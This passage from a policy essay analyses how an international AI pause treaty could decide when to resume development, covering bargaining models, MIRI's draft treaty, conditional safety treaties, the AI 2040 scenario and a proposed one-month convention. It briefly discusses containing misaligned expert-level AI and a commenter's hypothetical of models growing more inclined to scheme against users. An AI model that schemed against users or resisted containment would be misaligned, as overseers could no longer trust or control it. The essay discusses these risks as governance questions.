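Negotiators could also exclude some outcomes and leave the rest open. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit not to consider anything that isn't on the list, and later bargain freely over what is. A pause treaty could, for example, exclude any single increase in the cap of more than tenfold, as well as any ban lasting more than ten years. This would assure cautious governments that the cap couldn't be lifted all at once, and governments eager to build that the ban wouldn't be permanent. These limits would also reduce how much either side could lose in later bargaining, and therefore the danger of hold-up. But if the organization found that a twentyfold increase was safe,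 the parties would have to break the agreement to allow it.

### Formal and real authority

Somebody also has to find good rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A manager who knows little about a question will often approve whatever a well-informed subordinate recommends. Giving the subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, but the manager loses some control.

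Governments can't keep full control over the resumption rule and also get the full benefit of an independent organization's effort. Suppose they have a 60% chance of working out for themselves which rule they want, and they impose it whenever they do. The organization's research can then decide the matter at most 40% of the time, so its staff have less reason to work hard on a proposal. If governments do no research of their own, the staff's work always matters, but the resulting rule may suit the staff better than it suits governments.

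Finke gives the organization no formal power to adopt rules, but it could have a lot of real authority. According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate's real authority depends partly on overload, urgency and having several superiors. Finke's organization would answer to as many as 33 governments, and those governments would have to decide quickly towards the end of the fifth year. Many would have few experts able to evaluate a frontier model and might simply accept the organization's advice.

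The United States and China would have the resources to check the organization's work and reject it, so its real authority would be weakest over the two governments whose agreement matters most. The organization would also depend on AI companies for much of its technical information. This could give the companies some of its real authority, and is one way capture could begin.

### What governments learn during the pause

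Deferral is more attractive if governments will know more when they write the rules than when they sign. Koremenos, whose account of coffee quotas supports the use of fixed terms, models this formally in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In the model, states learn how an agreement divides the gains only through experience with it. This uncertainty favors a fixed term, after which they can renegotiate. The case for a fixed term is weaker if results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then find it harder to learn how the agreement is working, which makes renegotiation less useful.

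Koremenos's later paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also predicts that states will use finite terms more when they dislike risk and less when such terms are costly. Data on a random sample of treaties support both predictions. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that just over half of environmental agreements in a random sample had a finite duration, compared with more than 80% of economic ones.

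An AI pause would involve great uncertainty about who gains, but also a lot of noise. If five years went by without a serious incident, governments couldn't easily tell whether the cap had prevented one, companies had been careful, or everyone had been lucky. The uncertainty is a reason to renegotiate in year 5, but the noise weakens that case. Governments could strengthen the case by planning research for the pause that would separate these explanations, such as testing the same safety method on models of several sizes below the cap.

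Parties can also abandon an agreement as they learn whom it favors. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, study agreements that favor one party and that any party can leave at any moment. The parties find out which one is favored only as disputes arise. In a model like this, a party stays as long as it thinks it is likely enough to be the favored one. Vague terms slow this learning and can keep the agreement going longer.

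A pause could be in the most danger when the new body publishes its draft resumption rules. Until then, the US and Chinese governments can both hope that the rules will suit them. A precise draft would show which country's developers were likely to meet the conditions first, and the other government might then give notice of withdrawal. If the parties had agreed on the rules at the start, they would have had this argument before anyone relied on the pause.

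### Whether open terms can attract more members

In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (working paper 2012, journal article 2016), Battaglini and Harstad found a case in which an incomplete agreement can attract more countries than a complete one. In their model, countries pollute and can invest in green technology. If a treaty can specify both emissions and investments, its members avoid hold-up, but most countries prefer to stay outside and benefit from the members' efforts.

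Now suppose the treaty can't specify investments. A country with a lot of green technology can expect the others to demand larger cuts from it in the next round of negotiations, so countries invest little when a new round is close. A long agreement reduces this problem, but only a large coalition is willing to commit to one. If a country stays out, the remaining members may therefore choose a short agreement and invest less, which hurts the country that stayed out and so gives it a reason to join. Under some conditions, the result is as good as if the countries could specify everything.

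The threat works only if hold-up would do real damage. If countries have a cheap technology that starts working soon after they invest in it, the prospect of another negotiation won't discourage investment much. A short agreement is then not much worse than a long one, so staying outside becomes attractive again.

This gives limited support to leaving an AI pause incomplete. A country that wanted the pause to succeed, but hoped others would make the sacrifices, might join to keep it from becoming short and weak. A country that hoped to overtake the members would have no such reason, because a short, weak pause would suit it. The gap is also different. The treaty in Battaglini and Harstad's model leaves out investments, but it can still set emission levels and last a long time. An AI treaty that left its resumption rules open would be vague about how long its main restriction lasted, and that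 length is what leads countries to join.

### How the default outcome limits the rules

Fearon argues in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* that states have to bargain over terms before they can enforce any. The default outcome limits which terms they can agree on. The basic idea comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (1978), which considers votes on public budgets. If officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it, voters compare it with what happens after a rejection. The worse that fallback is for voters, the more the officials can get them to accept.

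To apply this to a pause, let the strictness of the rules run from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (a full ban). State A wants 8 and state B wants 3. Each loses one point for every unit between its ideal and the rule that takes effect. Both must consent to any new rule.

Suppose the ban stays at 10 if A and B fail to agree. A would lose two points, so A accepts any rule within two units of 8, which means 6 to 10. B would lose seven points, so B accepts any rule on the scale. They can therefore agree only on a rule from 6 to 10. If restrictions lapse to 0 instead, B would lose three points and accepts only 0 to 6, while A would lose eight and accepts anything. They can then agree only on a rule from 0 to 6. A and B have the same preferences in both cases, but 6 is the only level of strictness they could agree on under both defaults.

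The outcome within these ranges depends on who makes the proposal. If one state can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it chooses the rule it likes best among those the other will accept:

| Default outcome | Rules both accept | Result if A proposes | Result if B proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban stays at 10 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Restrictions lapse to 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 |

In this example, A does at least as well when the ban continues by default and B makes the offer as when the ban lapses by default and A makes the offer. Governments may therefore care more about the default than about who drafts the rules.

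The limits apply to an expert organization too. Suppose its research shows that the right strictness is 5. If the ban continues by default, A will reject a proposal of 5 unless the evidence changes what A wants. If the research points to 7 and restrictions lapse by default, B will reject a proposal of 7. Restrictions lapse by default under Finke's plan, so strict rules are the ones at risk of rejection.

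The range can also shrink to a single point. If A wants 10 and the ban stays at 10, A refuses any change, so the full ban is the only possible outcome. If B wants 0 and restrictions lapse to 0, B refuses every rule, so the only possible outcome is unregulated resumption. The organization can't solve either deadlock by writing a better draft.

Side payments don't necessarily help. When A wants a strictness of 10 and B wants 3, moving from 10 to 9 loses A one point and gains B one point, so there is no surplus to share. If B instead lost two points per unit of strictness, it could compensate A for the reduction and still be better off. The states could then agree, but A would be paid for giving up its veto. This is the hold-up problem again, and B would have had less reason to invest in anything that made resumption more valuable.

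If the rules go to a middle value such as 5 when talks fail, A will accept only 5 or more and B only 5 or less, so the rules stay at 5. Any default from 3 to 8 would stay in place for the same reason. A compromise default is therefore a resumption rule that the parties have written in advance. That may be a good choice if they can agree on it, but they haven't deferred very much.

New evidence can change these results by changing what governments want. Suppose safety research goes well and both states want rules three units looser, so that A wants 5 and B wants 0. If the ban continues by default, both would now accept any rule from 0 to 10, and they can bargain to a reasonable one. If restrictions lapse by default, B would reject any rule.

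Suppose the research goes badly and both governments want rules two units stricter than at the start, so that A wants 10 and B wants 5. Under a lapse they could agree on anything from 0 to 10, but under a continuing ban A wouldn't accept any change. So each default leaves room for compromise when the evidence has moved both governments away from it. Finke hopes that beliefs will converge, but the room for compromise also depends on where they converge.

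This analysis assumes that both states stay in the agreement. Suppose instead that B can leave, that its departure would end all restrictions, and that both states have their original preferences. B loses seven points if it stays under a full ban and three if it leaves, plus any penalty from lost reputation or retaliation. If that penalty is less than four points, B would rather leave, and it can use the threat to bargain as if the default were 0. A treaty can therefore formally keep the ban in place and still give A much less bargaining power than a reader of its text would expect.

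If governments raise the cap in steps, each new cap may become the default for the next negotiation. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found that this kind of default makes conflicts worse when preferences change over time. Even people with very similar preferences can act as if they strongly disagreed, and if they are patient enough, their negotiations can stop completely.

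A cautious government might believe that a cap of 10C is safe today but refuse to allow it, because the government would need everyone's consent to return to C if it changed its mind. The parties could make refusal less likely by raising the cap for one year at a time, with an automatic return to C unless they renewed the increase. But any models that companies had trained under the higher cap would still exist.

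## The MIRI draft treaty, under which two governments must agree to resume

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong public "buy-in".

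The signatories didn't say who would judge whether scientists agree, how to measure buy-in, or whose public counts. They asked that nobody lift the ban before both conditions held, but didn't promise that it would end once they did. The words "will be done" also make the test demanding, because scientists would have to agree on how developers will behave as well as on whether safe superintelligence is possible.

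Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes the argument that followed the statement. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. He objected to a ban that lasts until someone proves safety, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, had thought this condition was a concession to people like Ball. The physicist Max Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

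Tegmark's answer is a good defense of a public statement, but governments drafting a treaty have to write the definitions themselves. In November 2025 MIRI published its draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

### What the draft restricts, and when it might stop

Finke's cap of 10²⁴ operations comes from this draft. MIRI set it slightly below the frontier of the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Because people could still use those models, the draft also limits further training of them to 10²³ operations. A developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The draft bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train.

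MIRI offers four examples of conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved such problems for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

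World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power, and MIRI says the details remain open to debate. None of the four conditions appears in the draft's fifteen articles, so governments that adopted the articles as written would be free to ignore them. The list also omits public buy-in, the Statement's second condition.

The articles do establish a decision-making body, the Executive Council, which sets policy and the budget. Its only members at the start are the United States and China. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body runs the monitoring and proposes changes to the thresholds. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Both governments must also agree on this appointment, so they could deadlock over it before any threshold change is proposed.

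### A proposal to raise the cap and one to lower it

If the technical body wants to raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, it can first test models that developers have trained within the existing limits, under Article XIII. The Director-General then proposes the new number. Article III requires consensus for every "proactive" decision of the Council, so the cap goes up for everyone if both governments accept the proposal and stays at 10²⁴ if either refuses.

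MIRI leaves unclear what happens if a government doesn't respond to a proposed change. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the technical body updates the thresholds itself and each government may veto the result, which suggests that a change takes effect unless a government objects. But in the draft's commentary, MIRI writes that relaxing a threshold takes the Council's consensus, which suggests that a government could block the change by not responding. Negotiators would need to settle this, because a government might find it much easier to say nothing than to publicly endorse a higher cap.

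Suppose researchers discover a training method that needs only a tenth of the computation, and the Director-General wants to cut the cap to 10²³. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can make the cut immediately, but it lasts only thirty days unless both governments approve keeping it. If either refuses, the cap returns to 10²⁴.

| Change | Who can start it | Result if one of the two governments objects |
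|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap | Technical body | Cap stays at 10²⁴ |
| Lower the cap for good | Technical body | Cap stays at 10²⁴ |
| Lower the cap in an emergency | Director-General alone | Cap returns to 10²⁴ after thirty days |
| Allow one training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer | The run doesn't start |
| End the ban on superintelligence | Executive Council | Ban stays |

Either government can therefore keep the cap at its present number by vetoing any proposal to raise or lower it. But a constant cap can allow increasingly dangerous systems. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. A government that wanted more capable AI could then veto every cut and wait for methods to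 improve. MIRI's remedy is the ban on research, so the strictness of the cap depends on how well that ban works. MIRI acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

A government that wants a stricter pause can also have its inspectors refuse every run above 10²² operations, which would reduce the working limit a hundredfold without a vote. The other government can't use its own inspectors to permit a run.

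The emergency clause might help a government that wants to loosen the cap, because MIRI doesn't limit emergency changes to cuts. A Director-General who thought an outside rival was about to overtake the parties could argue that inaction was the danger and raise the cap for thirty days. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The new model would still exist after the old cap returned. Negotiators could avoid this by allowing the Director-General only to lower the cap.

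Article I bans superintelligence, so even a much higher cap wouldn't permit it. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Even a perfectly aligned system might have that ability, and it would then be illegal. To permit superintelligence, the Council would have to amend the agreement, again by consensus. The other parties may recommend amendments but can't vote on them.

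The draft treaty matches the case in the earlier model of defaults where the ban continues unless both governments agree to end it, so the more cautious government is in the stronger position. MIRI counts this as a strength, because short-term pressure to relax the rules would have to persuade both governments. But if both come under pressure at once, Washington and Beijing could agree to resume too early, and other countries could not stop them, though they would all share the danger.

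### Staying in and getting out

The agreement has no end date. The Council must call a review conference of all parties every three years, but the conference can't change anything without the Council. Like the 1990 review of the whaling ban, these reviews have a set date but no set consequence if they end without agreement.

A state may leave the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice, compared with four in Finke's plan. During the notice period, it must place its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment under control that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. If it works towards superintelligence after leaving, the remaining parties may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

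In principle, this makes the veto much more powerful than under Finke's plan, which lets a government that dislikes the resumption rules leave and resume. Under MIRI's draft, the cautious government can keep refusing, and the other would be no better off leaving. But it is hard to see who would take the chips away from the United States or China, though the threat is more credible against smaller states. A departing member would also keep its vote on the Council that has to approve where the chips go, since the draft has no rule suspending it.

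MIRI admits that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and gives the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. It mentions stronger measures that the draft doesn't adopt. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers that permanently disable the chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing the chips' licenses. These measures would make it harder to escape a deadlock by leaving, but they would also make signing much riskier for a government that expected to be the one asking for a higher cap.

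A government that can't get the other's agreement to resume might cheat instead. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site also needs the Council's consensus, so either government can block an inspection of its own territory. To detect cheating, each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and whatever routine monitoring the technical body could provide.

### The case for a long halt and a small council

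MIRI expects that the halt may last for decades, mainly because alignment is probably difficult and people would find it hard to be confident that a solution worked. MIRI says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for it to take a long time. Even if somebody solved it quickly, governments would also need years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.

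MIRI adds that leaders could shorten the halt if they later decided a shorter one was acceptable. This is very important to the argument, because preparing for a long halt has few drawbacks if ending it early is easy. But under the draft's voting rules, both governments have to change their minds. If alignment research succeeds after eight years and only one government is convinced, the halt continues. That may be the right result if the unconvinced government understands the evidence better. But that government may also be using its veto to protect a military position or win a trade concession, and the articles don't require it to give a reason.

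An earlier MIRI version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have made such a deadlock less likely. It gives the Council fifteen seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. If the Council can't reach consensus on a new threshold within 24 hours, a majority of members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six could raise the threshold even if the United States and China both objected. However, every party must accept any amendment to the main text.

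The November draft leaves both kinds of decision to two governments. MIRI argues that the structure should reflect who has power over AI, and that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few parties have to approve changes. Two vetoes are a large improvement on Finke's 33. Neither leading power would be likely to obey a vote it had lost on something this important, either. But the two vetoes belong to the governments with the most to gain or lose from each other's progress, and MIRI expects that other powerful states may join the Council. Each new member would add a veto unless the parties changed the voting rule.

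### Does the draft have an exit plan?

Some critics complain that the draft has no detailed exit plan. They would rather continue development under tight controls, with the most capable AI systems that people can safely manage doing much of the safety research. One of the draft's defenders replied that it creates a body with the power to change the rules, and that this body can judge safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low) once developers can present credible ones. On this view, such a plan would be make-believe if written today, and people who know more should write it later.

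The critics replied that if the body starts approving development, the world is back to controlled development, which the critics had wanted all along. They also argued that the draft would delay the evidence the body would have to rely on. Researchers learn about alignment partly by experimenting on capable models, and a ban on training such models and improving their algorithms would slow this work. One critic added that agreements of this kind had often broken down in war games, so the world might wait a decade for evidence and still not get it.

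MIRI had anticipated part of this objection. It considered whether AI systems could do the alignment research during a short pause, and judged this too risky because early systems might not be able to solve the hard problems, and systems that could might already be too dangerous to trust. The critics think such systems can do useful work under the right controls. This disagreement, more than the draft's wording, determines whether a long halt looks like time to prepare or a loss of useful research.

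Article IV contains a partial way out. The technical body may authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other work that the Director-General considers safe, including runs above 10²⁴ operations. A defender of the draft suggested that safety researchers could ask the body for more computation and that independent experts could check their requests. This would let evidence accumulate while the general cap stayed in place. But each exception is subject to a veto, and a government that suspected the other of using "safety research" to advance its own AI would have good reason to refuse.

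The defenders have shown that somebody would have the authority to end the halt, but not that the two governments would agree to end it. A safety case that convinces Washington may not convince Beijing, particularly if an American company wrote it and would profit first. MIRI's outline of later stages doesn't address this either. In the fifth stage the world works on the problems blocking safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it puts the solutions into practice, but the outline doesn't require anyone to decide that the fifth stage is over.

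### A treaty that leaves the start of the pause to experts

Another proposal would leave even the start of the pause to be decided later. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* asks governments to promise now that they will halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would determine when that point has come. Because no developer would have to stop at signing, this treaty should be easier to accept than MIRI's. But governments would have to trust the institutes to notice the danger in time.

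*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the proposal. The institutes would set and revise a computation threshold and periodically test models above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make sure its development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues give no separate procedure for ending such a pause. The natural reading is that a developer resumes by changing the model or its safeguards and satisfying the institutes. But they say both that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and that governments should pause development if the institutes determine that it does. The institutes might be neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous. Development of that model would stay paused if a pause lasts until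 the institutes are convinced, but would resume if a pause lasts only while they can show danger.

The institutes could also disagree, and the proposal has no voting rule for a case in which the British institute finds a model too dangerous and the American one doesn't. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to examine a model closely only if the developer is in its own country. Each institute would then have to accept the others' results. When their paper appeared, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work. China would have had to choose one before it had a say in starting or ending a pause.

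Most of the other proposals they review provide for revising thresholds, but mainly to tighten them as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, comes closer to an exit rule. It would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms are available, so someone would again have to decide what is adequate.

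The institutes may not yet have the methods for that decision. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A test can reveal a dangerous ability and so justify a pause, but if testers later fail to find the ability, they may have missed it. Until they have better tests, institutes that required firm evidence both to start and to end a pause could start one and then have no accepted way to end it.

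## AI plans that leave decisions to later negotiation

MIRI's draft specifies which governments vote on a change to the cap. Some other plans leave even that open, leaving governments to work out each decision when it comes up. The most detailed of them is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a year-by-year scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted a race to superintelligence that ends in disaster. *Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down, and in its scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

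### Two pauses and a rising ceiling

The scenario contains two pauses. In the first, all new training stops while the two governments declare where their AI chips are and negotiate the terms for restarting. Training then resumes in data centers that both sides can inspect, and companies have to publish their research methods. Alexander (2026) wrote some of the scenario's text but gives only his own views in *Introducing Plan A*. He writes that in the early 2030s the governments then set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together, at the same rate.

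They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. They stop there, Alexander says, because people can still keep such systems locked inside secure data centers if the systems' goals turn out to be wrong, which wouldn't work with a superintelligence. Huge numbers of these systems then do alignment research, and development restarts around 2040, once people are very sure that alignment is solved. If it remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo.

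Each country regulates its own companies, and the other countries can check what those companies are doing. No global regulator makes these decisions. Alexander expects the rest of the world to join as observers with almost no voting power, in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

| Decision | Who makes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| End the first halt | US and Chinese governments | They negotiate |
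| Raise the capability ceiling | The same two governments | Both raise it together |
| Ban a training method | National regulators, then leaders | They bargain case by case |
| Pause at human-expert level | Governments in the deal | They agree to pause |
| Restart towards superintelligence | Governments, then AI systems | Near-certainty that AI is aligned |

In the last row, which comes from Alexander, governments would give their AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons once they were sure the systems were aligned. The systems would also advise on how long to wait before building superintelligence, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if they advised it. The harder decision therefore comes before the handover, when somebody has to certify that the systems are aligned, using evidence that would come largely from the same systems' research.

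Permission to wait indefinitely may also be worth less than it seems, because the deal may not last. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario's estimate of about a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have only about a 27% chance of lasting twenty years intact. A government that wanted five more years of evidence before the restart would have to weigh that evidence against a more than one-in-four chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired in the meantime.

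The first pause would be costly partly because nobody would know when it would end. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one that would follow a decision to dismantle the whole chip supply chain, because investors would fear that governments might never lift the pause. Another commenter replied that investors would also see a good chance of a quick restart, and thought 30% was about twice as high as it should be. Both were guessing, but written resumption rules would have given investors a better basis for judging when the pause might end.

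### A dispute in 2031

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning while people use it. This would be very valuable commercially, but regulators judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and a model that kept learning could acquire abilities nobody had tested. American regulators want a ban, while Chinese regulators see no problem. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and the two argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. In general, the scenario's governments end up banning whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

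The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario contains only half a deal. The scenario describes in detail how governments would monitor chips and how each could destroy the other's chips, but gives no procedure for deciding what developers may do with them. The reviewer points out that agreements are normally meant to narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to let a case end differently than it would in a contest of power. In the scenario, transparency only ensures that both sides are well informed when they start threatening each other.

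In the example, the capability ceiling stays where it is unless both governments raise it, but a new training method remains legal until they agree to ban it. A government that wants faster progress can therefore gain from methods that get around the ceiling. Continual learning is one such method, because a model could pass its test and exceed the ceiling a month later. MIRI's draft avoids this gap by banning such research in advance, but it also bans much harmless research.

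Threats are particularly dangerous here because of what the authors call mutually assured compute destruction. Under the deal, each country would build its new data centers where its rival could easily seize or destroy them, America in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the chips they had added since signing. Without this destruction, a race that resumed after several years of construction would be far faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare that ten times as much computation might make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times as fast.

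This means a government would lose a lot by leaving, which should keep governments in the deal when they dislike a decision. But the two countries wouldn't necessarily lose equally. The reviewer suggests that China might rely less on AI chips than the United States does, and could gain a relative advantage if both lost them. China's threat to end the deal would then be more believable, and it could use the threat to get its way in disputes about the ceiling.

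The reviewer also compares the arrangement with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that a missile is in the air and each side knows that the other can see it. A warning about AI would come from a panel of experts who often disagree, so a government might destroy its rival's data centers over a false alarm, or use a doubtful alarm as an excuse to do so.

### What the authors answered

A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and still thought they had chosen well. They would gladly adopt a better international decision procedure if someone proposed one, and might later work on one themselves. The member said that even without one, with countries improvising case by case, research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation.

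The comparison with the present is fair, but it doesn't address the reviewer's objection. In a rejoinder, the reviewer said the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be exchanging a diffuse risk from AI for a definite one, a rival's power to cripple the economy, without knowing how the two countries would settle disputes that might lead the rival to use that power. The reviewer doubts that the omission is an accident, because a procedure that Washington liked would tend to be one that Beijing didn't. A vote between two governments could tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

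The plan relies partly on transparency in place of a formal procedure. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes transparency as the main way the regime decides on its rules. It quotes the plan's authors as saying that if one country dislikes another's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a government regulator might lack expertise or be captured by the companies, whereas outside scientists could judge published research for themselves. This is a safeguard against capture, but outside scientists can't ban anything, so governments would still need to decide whose judgment counted.

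A commenter on the announcement imagined how this might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics come to suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American institute responsible has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time its talks with India make progress, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. Later tests provide some evidence that the models have become more inclined to scheme against their users, and the president has to decide whether a rising test score is enough reason to threaten other leaders.

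The story is invented, but it illustrates a weakness of bargaining case by case. No single step is dangerous enough to justify a crisis between governments, so each one is allowed and the steps accumulate. The commenter guessed that the arrangement would slow progress by a factor of two at most. A standing body that could suspend a technique for ninety days while it investigated would help, because small cases would no longer need a president's attention.

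Negotiating later also favors whoever takes part in the negotiations. Another commenter argued that any plan that spreads power widely has a similar version in which the governments carrying it out keep more of the power, and that they will prefer that version. The US and Chinese governments could keep every rule that protects them from each other and drop the ones that protect the public's privacy. The team member replied that a group of governments, some of them democracies, is much less bad than a single dictator. That is true, but if other countries have little voting power, they can do little to stop those two governments from changing the terms.

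### Bargaining over the thresholds

Friedman makes a related criticism, that both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability thresholds, who inspects sites linked to the military, and who gains most after the slowdown. The scenario gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. These terms would attract Beijing, but Washington might refuse them for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspectors can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but they can't create terms that both sides prefer to no deal.

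The scenario assumes a wise American government but requires other countries to act as they realistically would. Alexander argues that China, being behind, would see an enforced tie as a gain. In reply to the earlier review, the team member added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. In both cases, though, the side that is ahead must still be persuaded, and the scenario handles this by assuming that side's leaders are wise.

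Alexander also thinks advanced AI would create so much wealth that everyone could be satisfied. This would help with disputes about money but not much with Friedman's main concern, because only one country can be ahead, even if both become richer.

Kokotajlo has since changed part of the plan. He told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to let nothing important happen before the deal with China, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects Chinese developers to slow down as well, because they build largely on American progress. The plan would then no longer have to assume an American government willing to accept limits. But that government would have less to offer China in negotiations, unless it kept the right to lift the limits if China refused.

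Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can take back, and outside help in resolving disputes. Governments would practice making joint decisions while little was at stake. The drawback is that this takes time, and Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

### A one-month pause and a convention

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes a much shorter pause. He suggests that the United States promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month when AI is about to dramatically accelerate technological progress, and use that month to hold a convention on how to govern what comes next. Forethought, the research group that published the proposal, lists an article by MacAskill on such a convention under January 26, 2026.

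A panel of leading experts would decide when to start, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators. MacAskill wants them to act before AI is dangerous enough to take over or one country has become far stronger than the rest, but late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI systems can help with the negotiations. Any country that verifiably paused its own frontier development and didn't steal American models could send delegates. The United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter was largely written by the United States.

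The convention would draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, the spread of AI systems, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill argues that the short pause is feasible because, if the American lead is longer than a month, the United States can stop for a month without losing it.

American developers may resume on day 31 even without an agreement, and this is the most important fact for bargaining. A foreign delegation that rejects the American draft faces an American race to superintelligence. This is the case in the earlier example of states A and B where restrictions lapse and the state that wants looser rules makes the offer, so that state gets exactly the rule it wants. The deadline puts little pressure on the American government, which could also extend the pause if it wanted stricter terms.

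Attending the convention also has a drawback. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind. A Chinese government that ignored the convention and kept working could cut the gap to about six months. If it paused, it would give up that month for a chance to comment on an American text. Delegates might get better terms by making their own pause, or their supply of chips and equipment, conditional on getting a vote.

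Thirty days is also very little time to write good rules. MacAskill lists nine subjects, not counting any new ones that turn up, which leaves about three days for each. AI systems could draft and compare proposals quickly, but they couldn't make delegates trust one another or give legislators time to approve the result. Friedman points out that formal treaties in the United States need the Senate's consent. Delegates might therefore sign texts within the month without putting any binding restrictions in place.

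MacAskill expects people to do much of the work in advance, as the drafters of new constitutions often do. That would improve the rules, but it would give a large advantage to delegations that arrived with finished drafts. The American delegation would probably be the best prepared. If the convention ran out of time, it could extend the pause, but delegates who expected an extension would have less reason to compromise in the first month.

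A commenter on the proposal worried that the expert panel might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress wasn't exploding, or that everyone might wait for a threshold that never came while smaller dangers accumulated. The same commenter saw an advantage in the uncertainty, because governments that doubt the threshold will ever be reached may promise more than they otherwise would. But those governments might try to break their promises if the panel later declared that the threshold had been reached.

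### Agreeing on a procedure before a measure

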